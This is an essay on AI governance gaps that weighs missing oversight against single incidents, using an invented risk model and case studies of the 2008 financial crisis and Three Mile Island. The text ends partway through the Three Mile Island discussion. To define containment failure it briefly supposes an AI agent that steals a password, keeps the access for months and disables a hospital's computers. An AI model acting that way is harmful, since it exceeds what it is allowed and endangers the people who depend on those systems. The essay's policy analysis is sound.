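# The AI governance vacuum: is missing oversight more dangerous than any single incident?

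## What the claim says and how to test it

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, public agencies and company rules that people use to try to control how developers build AI systems and what those systems do in use. Many people who study the risks of AI think it has large gaps. Some argue that these gaps are more dangerous than any single accident, because every accident becomes more likely, harder to notice and harder to stop when nobody is responsible for preventing it. Others reply that accidents prompt governments to act and that engineers learn from them. The dispute affects practical choices, such as whether a legislature with limited time should set up a general safety agency or ban one dangerous use of AI.

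### Terms

An incident is an event at a particular time and place in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. In early 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as if the car had stopped half a metre short of the pedestrian. Records often combine the two. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025).

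A serious event need not end in catastrophe, because somebody may notice it and stop it. Containment failure means that nobody does so in time. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, steals a password. Containment has worked if the victim's security staff lock the agent out within the hour, and has failed if the agent keeps its access for months and then disables a hospital's computers.

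In a governance vacuum, no body has the mandate, information and power to prevent or stop a serious harm. The vacuum is partial if a body has only one or two of these. In California, for example, companies must report AI catastrophes within fifteen days. According to an April 2026 op-ed in The Progressive, companies face penalties for breaking the rules, but the state lacks the authority to shut down a dangerous system during a crisis. The op-ed's complaint that no government body has the power to do anything about such catastrophes is therefore slightly overstated.

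Two recent surveys suggest that governance vacuums are usually partial. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated countries on their readiness. About a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery. Some countries are therefore prepared to respond to emergencies but lack a steady flow of incident reports to alert them. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 policy instruments from 0 to 3 on how far each deals with eight areas of risk. In 58% of the pairings the instrument did not address the risk, in 30% it only mentioned it, and in 2% it had both provisions and a means of enforcing them. A score of zero does not prove a vacuum, because another law may cover the same risk, and the scale does not distinguish well-drafted provisions from poor ones at the same level.

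Self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules with or without the backing of a public authority, can fill part of a governance vacuum. The op-ed in The Progressive notes that twelve frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) published voluntary safety frameworks in 2025. A company knows a great deal about its own models and can switch them off, but it may not do so when a rival is about to overtake it.

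Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts. Economists have ways of measuring it in finance, and EU law uses the term more narrowly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, includes a comment that gives an AI example: many AI services depend on a few very large cloud providers, so a breakdown of governance at one provider could spread to many services at once.

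Structural risk comes from incentives and arrangements among many actors, rather than from a single malfunction or ill-intentioned user. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from medicine. Reviewers of a study that found antibiotics useful against the symptoms of a certain disease worried that publishing it could lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, which might make bacteria more resistant. Nobody involved would have behaved badly. The paper calls this a systemic risk, and much of the literature on AI uses "structural" and "systemic" interchangeably. The terms are worth distinguishing because a bank failure that spreads from lender to lender may begin with one reckless bank, while antibiotic resistance can build up without a reckless party or a moment of collapse.

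A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of one or more catastrophes without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Most such wars would not end civilization, but any of them could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. A governance vacuum is a risk factor by this definition. It may also be a structural risk if it persists because each government or company fears losing ground by accepting rules first.

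### Who makes the claim, and where it comes from

Warnings about the lack of oversight were common in 2026. In *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, a video of August 31, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) discussed why "almost nobody is actually governing" a technology that had become one of the most charged issues in American politics. Earlier that year, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argued that the Trump administration's policy framework would discourage Congress from overseeing frontier AI while overriding state rules, leaving "a dangerous governance gap". Bills in Congress on the most capable systems had repeatedly stalled in committee.

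Others focus on timing. At a conference in Singapore in 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it would be a serious mistake to wait for a major AI disaster before acting, and drew a comparison with Chernobyl, Computer Weekly reported. Jev Wray (2026) complained in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* that safety tends to become urgent only after something has gone wrong.

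The claim goes further than calling the governance gap dangerous, because it ranks the gap above every single incident. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a reason for this ranking, describing governance failure as a direct cause of other harms, especially racing between developers and unsafe deployment. If that is right, the gap helps cause the incidents. The idea is older than the current debate, and most of its parts appear in three works from 2019 and 2020.

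Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Analysts of misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and analysts of accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, structure, which assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person or company behaved differently. They suggest that the steepness of a slope may deserve more attention than whatever set off the avalanche.

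They see influence running both ways between AI and the situations in which people make decisions. If AI helped one state find and track another's nuclear weapons, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if every AI system had worked as designed. They compare this to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered. The situation in which people work can also produce what looks like a plain accident.

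The Uber crash is their evidence for this. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A narrow rule requiring test cars to keep their emergency brakes on would have addressed this particular danger, but the structural account also gives a reason to expect other shortcuts at Uber and at any company under the same pressure.

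The "structural" category has drawn criticism. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Another participant noted that negligence is unintended but still somebody's fault. Both remarks are fair, because an event can have both a structural cause and a culprit, and calling it structural can excuse the culprit. For deciding what to do, identifying which change would have lowered the risk matters more than the label.

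In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's entire long-term future, look at risk factors as well as separate dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. He borrowed the idea from public health, where epidemiologists study individual diseases but also ask how much illness of every kind would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asked the same about great-power war and guessed that removing it might eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He put the total risk at about one in six, so the reduction would be more than a percentage point, which he thought comparable to or larger than the risk from some of the separate dangers. These figures are one person's judgments, not measurements, but the method is useful because it expresses the effect of a condition in the same unit as a separate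 danger.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, restate Ord's definition of a risk factor to cover anything that can raise the probability of a catastrophe or reduce people's ability to respond to one. They apply it to AI itself, which might, for instance, speed up an arms race. Weak governance fits the definition just as well, and the reduced ability to respond matters most for the argument about the vacuum.

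In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, worked out how such conditions act. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. The probability p that a given danger causes extinction is the product of three others:

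p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Because the three multiply, halving any one of them halves p. According to the paper, planners should therefore compare relative changes in the three factors and ask which one they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid about to hit the Earth, g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, so money does more good when spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids or on securing food supplies.

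In this scheme, a risk factor is anything that weakens the layers themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give bad global governance as an example. They also describe how a distant event can disable a safeguard. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion stopped the airport from keeping taxiing aircraft apart from those taking off. The attack removed the safeguard that would have prevented the collision, though it did not cause the collision in any ordinary sense.

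The paper does not go as far as claiming that missing oversight is more dangerous than any single incident. The paper calls it "an open and important question" whether work on specific risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors achieves the most at the margin.

### The argument in four steps

Put together from these parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many different hazards share the same safeguards, such as incident reporting, outside testing, trained emergency staff and the legal power to halt a system.
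2. Where these safeguards are missing, protection is weaker against all of those hazards at once.
3. Where they are missing, nobody gathers the evidence that would show how much harm their absence does.
4. Closing the gap therefore removes more expected harm (the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up) than preventing any one incident.

The first step is partly true. For any danger that spreads in stages, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, a quick response once it is detected, and plans that the danger itself cannot disrupt. A public office that did these things well would help against both a runaway computer worm and an engineered virus. But recognizing each one takes different specialists, and a rule that makes laboratories screen DNA orders does not make self-driving cars safer. Grey and Segerie reach a similar view by looking at causes. They list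 race dynamics, corporate indifference and coordination failures among the "risk amplifiers" that make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. A national regulator could act directly on some of these, but not on others, such as a race between states.

The step about missing evidence is plausible but harder to handle. People used asbestos widely before anyone realized that it damaged health, and the op-ed in The Progressive warns that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself". But a believer in hidden harm can read an absence of reports as confirmation. For that absence to count as evidence, the claim needs an outside check, such as a comparison between places that require reports and places that do not, or an inquiry that later uncovers what went unreported. Oversight can also lead people to hide evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the threat of blame is an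 important reason for people to avoid creating risks, but often motivates them to conceal the ones they have created.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without estimates of how far oversight would reduce each hazard. A safeguard that reduces every hazard only slightly could prevent less harm than eliminating one hazard.

### Why the comparison is between changes in risk

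People can compare the dangers of a governance vacuum and an incident by asking how far the risk would fall if they changed one thing and left everything else alone. Ord asked this about war, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise distinguish their perspectives by what we imagine changing in each. It makes little sense to ask whether the vacuum or the incident is more harmful in itself, because a vacuum is a condition and an incident is an event. A town without a fire brigade suffers no damage until something catches fire. When a house burns down, the fire and the missing brigade were both necessary for the loss, and the damage can't be divided between them.

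One recent attempt to measure the gap directly illustrates the difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a capability-control gap at time t as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI in a given deployment and the second for the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The formula captures the worry that capabilities grow faster than control. But the paper acknowledges that it calibrates no common scale for the two terms, and that the choice of scale would affect both the size of the gap and its apparent speed of growth. Nobody can set a number of that kind against the damage from an incident. Probabilities of catastrophe do have a common scale.

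"Preventing an incident" also needs a fixed meaning. It could mean stopping only the next event of some kind, or ending that kind of event for good. The comparison below uses the second meaning because it achieves at least as much, which gives opponents of the claim the stronger case.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, only to show how the quantities interact. Suppose AI can cause ten kinds of serious event, each occurring at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years on average. Together they occur at a rate of 0.2 a year. Containment fails, and the event becomes a catastrophe, in 40% of cases without oversight and 10% with it.

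The rate of catastrophes is the rate of serious events multiplied by the share that escape containment. Without oversight this is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 a year. If events strike independently and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through ten years with no catastrophe is exp(−rate × 10), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rate × 10)

At a rate of 0.08 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 55%. With oversight, the rate falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the chance to 18%. If oversight instead stays as it was and one of the ten kinds of event is removed completely, serious events occur at 0.18 a year and catastrophes at 0.072, and the ten-year chance is 51%. Adding oversight therefore lowers the risk by 37 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing one kind of event.

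In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, oversight halves the rate of catastrophes twice, to a quarter, whereas removing one hazard in ten cuts it by a tenth. The example understates the benefit of oversight in one respect, because oversight here works only after a serious event has begun. If inspections and testing also halved the number of serious events, the ten-year chance of a catastrophe would drop to about 10%.

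The same numbers partly support the point about missing evidence. At 0.02 a year, any one kind of event has an 82% chance of not happening within a decade. After ten years, a government that waited to see which hazards were real would, on average, have seen no example of eight of the ten. It could learn about those eight from near misses and test results if somebody collected them.

### Where the argument fails

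The result depends on the ten hazards being equal in size. Suppose one hazard accounts for 0.18 of the total rate of 0.2, and the other nine share the remaining 0.02. Closing the gap still lowers the ten-year chance to 18%, because it acts on the total rate, but removing the dominant hazard lowers it to 8%. In that case the critics of the claim are right, and a legislature that could ban the dominant hazard would be making a mistake if it set up a general agency instead.

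Oversight that lowers containment failure from 40% to 10% prevents three quarters of all catastrophes, so removing a single hazard does better only if that hazard causes more than three quarters of them. In general, if oversight changes the failure rate from f₀ to f₁, removing a single hazard does better only if that hazard causes a share of catastrophes greater than 1 − f₁/f₀.

The example treats all catastrophes as equally bad, but a rare kind that would kill a thousand times as many people as the others could make up nearly all of the expected harm. Someone who believes that one danger, such as losing control of a very capable AI system, outweighs all others in this way has a reason to work on it directly. That reason is weaker if only a body with broad powers could remove the danger.

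The argument also fails if oversight is weak. If the new agency lowered containment failure only from 40% to 36%, the ten-year chance would be 51%, the same as if one hazard in ten were removed. An agency with a wide mandate and few competent staff might do no better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe regard regulators' lack of resources and competence as the main practical obstacle to structural remedies. There is also no authority above states that could set up an international regulator.

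The safeguards may also cover fewer hazards than their supporters suppose. Some events end too quickly to be contained, or do most of their damage at the start. If oversight improved containment for only five of the ten kinds of event, the ten-year chance would be 39%. That is still much better than removing one hazard, but the advantage has shrunk by more than half. If oversight worked for only one kind, removing that kind altogether would be better.

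| Invented case | Serious events a year | Containment failure | Catastrophes a year | Ten-year chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.20 | 40% | 0.080 | 55% |
| Oversight | 0.20 | 10% | 0.020 | 18% |
| No oversight, one of ten equal hazards removed | 0.18 | 40% | 0.072 | 51% |
| No oversight, dominant hazard removed | 0.02 | 40% | 0.008 | 8% |
| Weak oversight | 0.20 | 36% | 0.072 | 51% |
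| Oversight that works for five of ten hazards | 0.20 | 25% on average | 0.050 | 39% |

A government can take more than one course if it has the resources. If it removed the dominant hazard and also put oversight in place, the ten-year chance would be 2%. The choice becomes pressing when money, expertise or political attention is scarce.

The formula also leaves out connections between events. If one serious event tends to set off others, as systemic risk implies, catastrophes will cluster and the percentages will change. Stopping the first event in a chain would then be worth more than the table shows, whether a general agency or a narrow ban stopped it.

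### Two objections

The first objection is that incidents are easier to address than missing oversight. A government can often ban or repair a specific thing within months, while broad institutions take years to build and may never be built. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis.

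Suppose that removing one of the ten equal hazards costs the same as trying to close the gap, but that the removal is sure to succeed while the attempt to close the gap may fail and achieve nothing. Removing the hazard lowers the ten-year chance of catastrophe by 3.7 percentage points, and closing the gap would lower it by 36.9. Trying to close the gap is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above about one in ten. If the hazard caused 30% of serious events, that threshold would rise to about one in three. If it caused more than 75%, removing it would be the better choice even if closing the gap were certain to succeed. A person can therefore accept that the vacuum is the larger danger and still vote for the narrow measure, if they think an attempt to create a working regulator is too likely to fail.

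The other objection is that incidents are more informative, because an actual failure shows people which safeguard was missing, which they can seldom learn from a general argument about gaps. If so, an incident may make an attempt to close the gap more likely to succeed, and the order in which a government does things matters as well as the choice between them.

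## The 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis is the strongest historical case for the claim that missing oversight is more dangerous than any single incident. It also tests the objection that incidents are more informative, because a much smaller failure had exposed many of the same weaknesses ten years earlier.

### The warning of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. Its principals included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. At the end of 1997, the fund held about $28 of assets for every dollar of its own capital. By August 1998, it also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate the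 parties' payments, usually far more than they can lose.

That month Russia stopped paying part of its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets. LTCM had spread its money across many markets but followed similar strategies in each, so it lost money in all of them at once. By September almost 90% of its capital was gone. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, put the possible losses of the fund's 17 largest trading partners at $3 billion to $5 billion, too little to bankrupt its major creditors. Fed officials were more worried that if the creditors all rushed to sell their collateral, prices would fall, other investors would take losses and sell too, and some markets might stop working. The Fed called the main creditors together, and fourteen firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund, without any government money.

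Several regulators had partial information about LTCM. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, had received accounts showing the fund's leverage and derivatives, but it had no authority to judge whether a fund was taking too much risk. Bank examiners looked at what each bank could lose after subtracting collateral, and the amounts seemed small. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) heard rumours in August and learned that any dealings with LTCM were in affiliates it could not supervise. None of these regulators thought its information was important enough to pass on. GAO doubted that sharing it would have been enough, because the agencies measured exposures in a way that hid the links between markets.

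Officials had relied on lenders to keep LTCM in check. Days before the Fed's staff visited the fund, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money". In fact the lenders were competing for the fund's business and had relaxed their standards. Stricter lenders would have helped, but a firm tries to protect itself and gains nothing by taking less risk for the sake of other firms, as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) pointed out.

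### The exemption of 2000

The Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, asked Congress to let the SEC and the CFTC collect more information from unregulated affiliates. It did not ask Congress to let the two agencies set capital requirements for those affiliates, a power GAO thought necessary. According to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*, the group warned that regulating hedge funds directly could drive them offshore. Five years later the SEC issued a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register, but a federal court struck it down in 2006.

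Congress meanwhile reduced oversight. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, had warned about over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties negotiate privately rather than trade on an exchange. At a later joint congressional hearing, a lawmaker recalled that critics had ignored her and that two amendments to regulate the market had failed by wide margins. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then exempted most of these contracts from federal and state regulation. By June 2008 their notional value had reached $673 trillion.

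People drew different lessons from LTCM. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the official report on the 2008 crisis, records that Greenspan took the successful rescue as proof that a diverse financial sector could absorb shocks. Harvey Miller, the bankruptcy lawyer for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, told the Commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save Lehman because it had arranged a rescue for LTCM. Stanley O'Neal, then finance chief of Merrill Lynch, concluded that a longer panic would have irreparably harmed many firms, including his own. He later ran Merrill while it built up $55 billion of supposedly very safe mortgage securities, which cost it billions.

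These reactions weaken the objection that people learn more from incidents than from arguments about gaps in oversight. LTCM's near-collapse was a well-documented near miss, and official investigators correctly described the faults within about a year. Lenders tightened their terms for a while. But the rescue had worked, so those who trusted the existing arrangements could cite it as evidence for their view.

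### AIG and Lehman Brothers

A credit default swap is a derivative that works like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate them if a particular loan or bond goes unpaid. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the insurer American International Group (AIG) sold swaps covering $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, and its senior managers did not understand the terms. Insurers must ordinarily keep reserves against the claims they may have to pay, but AIG kept none against its swaps because the 2000 law barred state insurance regulators from supervising them.

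AIG had effectively picked its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks. The Commission concluded that the office lacked the capability to supervise a company of AIG's size, failed to recognize the danger in the swaps, and did not understand that its responsibility extended to the unit selling them (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

When mortgage securities lost value in 2007 and 2008, the contracts required AIG to post more and more collateral, and by September 2008 it was running out of cash. The federal government authorized $182.3 billion in aid for the company (GAO, 2011). The amount paid out peaked at $141.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, and the Fed eventually recovered its loans.

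Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the day before the Fed's first loan to AIG. Lehman had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, more than 900,000 derivatives contracts and about $1.2 trillion in claims from creditors, according to Fleming and Sarkar, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A month before the bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still asking who stood to lose from those contracts.

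The losses soon reached people who had never dealt with Lehman. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that investors withdrew money even from funds that had lent Lehman nothing. Those funds' managers then pulled out of commercial paper, the short-term loans that many companies use to pay their bills. Banks charged each other more for loans because they could not tell which of them would fail next.

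At the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011), members said that more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had stopped looking. Nearly $11 trillion of household and retirement savings had vanished, and four million families had lost their homes. In testimony that May, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides (2011), used lower figures of 24 million people and nearly $9 trillion. The members also said that, by one measure, the leverage of the five biggest investment banks had reached 40 to 1 by 2007, so a 3% fall in the value of their assets could wipe out all their capital.

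### Risk created inside the system

In 2002 the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin distinguished two sources of financial risk. Exogenous risk comes from outside the financial system, as when an earthquake destroys insured buildings. Endogenous risk comes from how people inside the system react to events and to each other. Danielsson and Shin compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians all adjusted their steps at the same moment to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more.

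Leverage can have the same effect on prices. A firm with $100 of assets and $2.50 of its own capital has a leverage of 40 to 1. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $1.50 of capital, and its leverage rises to 66 to 1. To return to 40 to 1, it must sell $39 of assets, leaving $60. A firm that started at 10 to 1 would have to sell only $9 of assets after the same fall. Selling is prudent for each firm, and a supervisor responsible for that firm alone would approve. But if many firms hold similar assets, their sales push prices down further and each of them has to sell again.

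The usual measure of a firm's risk can make this worse. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss that a firm will not exceed in 99 periods out of 100:

P(firm's loss ≤ VaR) = 0.99

If a bank's weekly value at risk (VaR) is $1 billion, it should expect to lose more than that in about one week in a hundred. Banks often estimate VaR from recent prices. During a boom, prices fluctuate less, so the estimate falls even as the actual danger grows, and a bank that sets its limits by VaR can borrow more. The estimate jumps only after prices have begun to drop, and many banks then have to cut back at the same time.

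VaR also leaves out what a firm's troubles would mean for everyone else. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a measure for this in *CoVaR* (2016). The CoVaR of the financial system is its value at risk given that a particular firm is in a particular state:

P(system's loss ≤ CoVaR, given the firm's state) = 0.99

ΔCoVaR is the difference between two such figures, one for a firm in distress and one for the same firm in an ordinary week:

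ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(firm's loss equals its VaR) − CoVaR(firm's loss equals its median)

When losses follow a joint normal distribution, the difference simplifies to 2.33 × ρ × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses, ρ is the correlation between the firm's losses and the system's, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations for 99%. The formula does not include the firm's own VaR. In the invented example below, two firms look equally risky on their own, and σ is $20 billion a week.

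| Invented firm | Its own weekly VaR | Correlation with the system | System's VaR in the firm's ordinary week | System's VaR when the firm is in distress | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 0.1 | $46 billion | $51 billion | $5 billion |
| B | $1 billion | 0.7 | $33 billion | $66 billion | $33 billion |

A supervisor who examined the firms separately would treat them alike, even though the system's VaR rises about seven times as much when firm B is in distress as when firm A is.

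ΔCoVaR does not show that firm B causes the extra losses, since the same fall in house prices may be hurting both B and the rest of the system. It also depends on data from fairly ordinary times. A 99% weekly measure describes the worst week in about two years, whereas a typical developed country has a systemic crisis about once in 43 years. ΔCoVaR compares two states of one firm under the same rules, so it can rank firms by how much they matter but cannot estimate how much safer better oversight would make the system.

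### Missing rules and bad rules

Closely supervised banks failed or needed rescue too. Citigroup, which had several federal regulators, took large losses on mortgage securities and survived with government help. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin testified at the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), having dissented from the Commission's findings. He noted that Spain, Britain and Australia also had housing bubbles, and that large institutions had failed in countries with very different regulations. If so, it is hard to blame the crisis on particular gaps in American law.

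Peter Wallison, another dissenting member, blamed government rules for the crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with implicit government backing, bought mortgages from lenders, and the government required a rising share of those mortgages to be loans to people with incomes at or below the median. Wallison argued that the companies could meet these targets only by lowering their standards, and that by June 2008 half of all American mortgages were subprime or otherwise risky. He wrote in a dissent quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the Commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis.

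Byron Georgiou, who had voted for the majority report, replied at the hearing that securities issued by Fannie Mae had held their value throughout the crisis while private ones collapsed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors expected the government to back Fannie Mae whatever the quality of its loans. The foreign bubbles Holtz-Eakin cited are stronger evidence against Wallison's case, because those countries financed mortgages differently.

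Even the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority blamed the crisis only partly on missing rules. It wrote that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Fed could have set national standards for mortgage lending, and it had received warnings about abusive loans. It had the mandate, the power and much of the information but did not act, so mortgage lending was not a governance vacuum in the sense used here.

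Bad rules were also part of the problem. The law let some financial companies choose their supervisor, and the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the companies that chose it. Angelides told the House committee that the large mortgage lender Countrywide had moved to that office because it was the weakest supervisor. He called the combination of unused powers and gaps in the rules "a dual problem".

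Even AIG is a mixed case, because it lost about as much by lending out securities that belonged to its state-supervised insurance subsidiaries as it did on its swaps. By September 16, 2008, the two businesses together had lost around $50 billion. Reserves against the swaps would have made the company much safer, but they would not have covered the losses from securities lending.

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable as well as each firm in it. Its supporters answer Holtz-Eakin that, although national rules differed, most supervisors still checked firms one at a time. Citigroup's examiners were not responsible for working out what would happen if Citigroup and its rivals all sold the same assets in the same week. On this view, closely supervised banks failed because nobody was overseeing the risks that firms created together.

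This reply explains the panic after Lehman's failure better than it explains the bad mortgages, which ordinary enforcement could have reduced. It also becomes unfalsifiable if every failure under supervision counts as proof of a gap at some higher level. One check is whether an institution already had the higher-level task. The Fed partly did, as GAO listed the overall stability of the financial system among the Fed's objectives in 1999. But the Fed had no general authority over the investment banks or AIG, and little information about how they were connected. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary during the crisis, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the repo market, where those banks took out short-term loans against collateral, had grown quickly "with no single regulator having a purview of it".

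The crisis therefore supports the claim mainly because oversight could have helped contain the damage. Housing bubbles formed under many kinds of regulation, and a US derivatives regulator would probably not have prevented the American one. But it could have forced AIG to hold reserves and told the Fed who was exposed to Lehman. In the summer of 2007, Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained, but they had no way of knowing whether that was true.

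### What the reforms left uncovered

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and set up a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. It also required many standard swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand collateral from both. International agreements made the largest banks hold extra capital and let regulators require more from all banks during booms. In the example of the two leveraged firms, capital rules like these move a firm from 40 to 1 towards 10 to 1, which reduces how much it must sell when prices fall.

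This fits the view that crises make new governance possible. LTCM, whose failure did little damage, had led to almost no new law.

Much of finance outside the banks still escaped close supervision. Dodd-Frank exempted family offices, firms that manage the wealth of a single family, from registering as investment advisers. One of them, Archegos, used swaps to build enormous positions in a few shares through several banks, none of which knew the total. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion, much like the losses LTCM's lenders had feared in 1998. The new council could place important non-bank companies under the Fed's supervision, but by the end of 2018 it had no companies left on its list. Congress also loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

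### Applying the case to AI

The weakness of supervising firms separately applies fairly directly to AI. A developer can test its own model thoroughly and still learn nothing about what happens when thousands of agents built on different models react to the same event. Customers may insist on products that are safe for them, as LTCM's lenders insisted on collateral, without protecting anyone else. Companies that can choose where to operate may look for the most lenient regulator, as Countrywide did.

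These financial measurements cannot be applied to AI. Financial supervisors could add up exposures because banks keep balance sheets in a common unit, and Adrian and Brunnermeier could estimate ΔCoVaR because markets record gains and losses every day. AI developers produce no comparable series of losses and have no common unit for measuring harm. A regulator could collect reports on AI systems for years and still be unable to calculate which company's failure would do the most damage to the others.

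An AI failure may also be harder to contain than a financial one. The Fed could stop a panic by lending money, because the immediate danger was a shortage of money, and AIG repaid its Fed loans with interest. If a dangerous AI model were stolen, no public body could reverse the theft in a similar way.

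## The Three Mile Island nuclear accident

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania best supports the objection that single incidents teach more than arguments about missing oversight and are easier to act on. Nobody died, investigators explained the accident within seven months, and power companies across the United States changed how they ran their plants. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, no other single event has had a greater effect on nuclear regulation.

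### The accident

In the type of reactor that failed, pumps push water through the hot core to steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water whose steam drives a turbine. The water around the core must keep flowing even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure around the core rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

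The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core. Operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was high, so they concluded that the system had too much water when it had too little. Emergency pumps were adding water, but the operators reduced the flow because instructors had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, called the block valve. About half of the core melted.

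The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem. That is a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, or what people there absorb from natural sources in three or four days. The largest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, less than a year's natural exposure. Later studies found negligible effects on physical health.

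### The investigation and the reforms

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission published its findings in October 1979 and concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human error. It did not put most of the blame on the operators, who had poor training and confusing procedures and faced more than a hundred alarms in the first minutes with no way to tell which ones mattered. The commission found that the worst health effect was mental distress, which was short-lived for most people.

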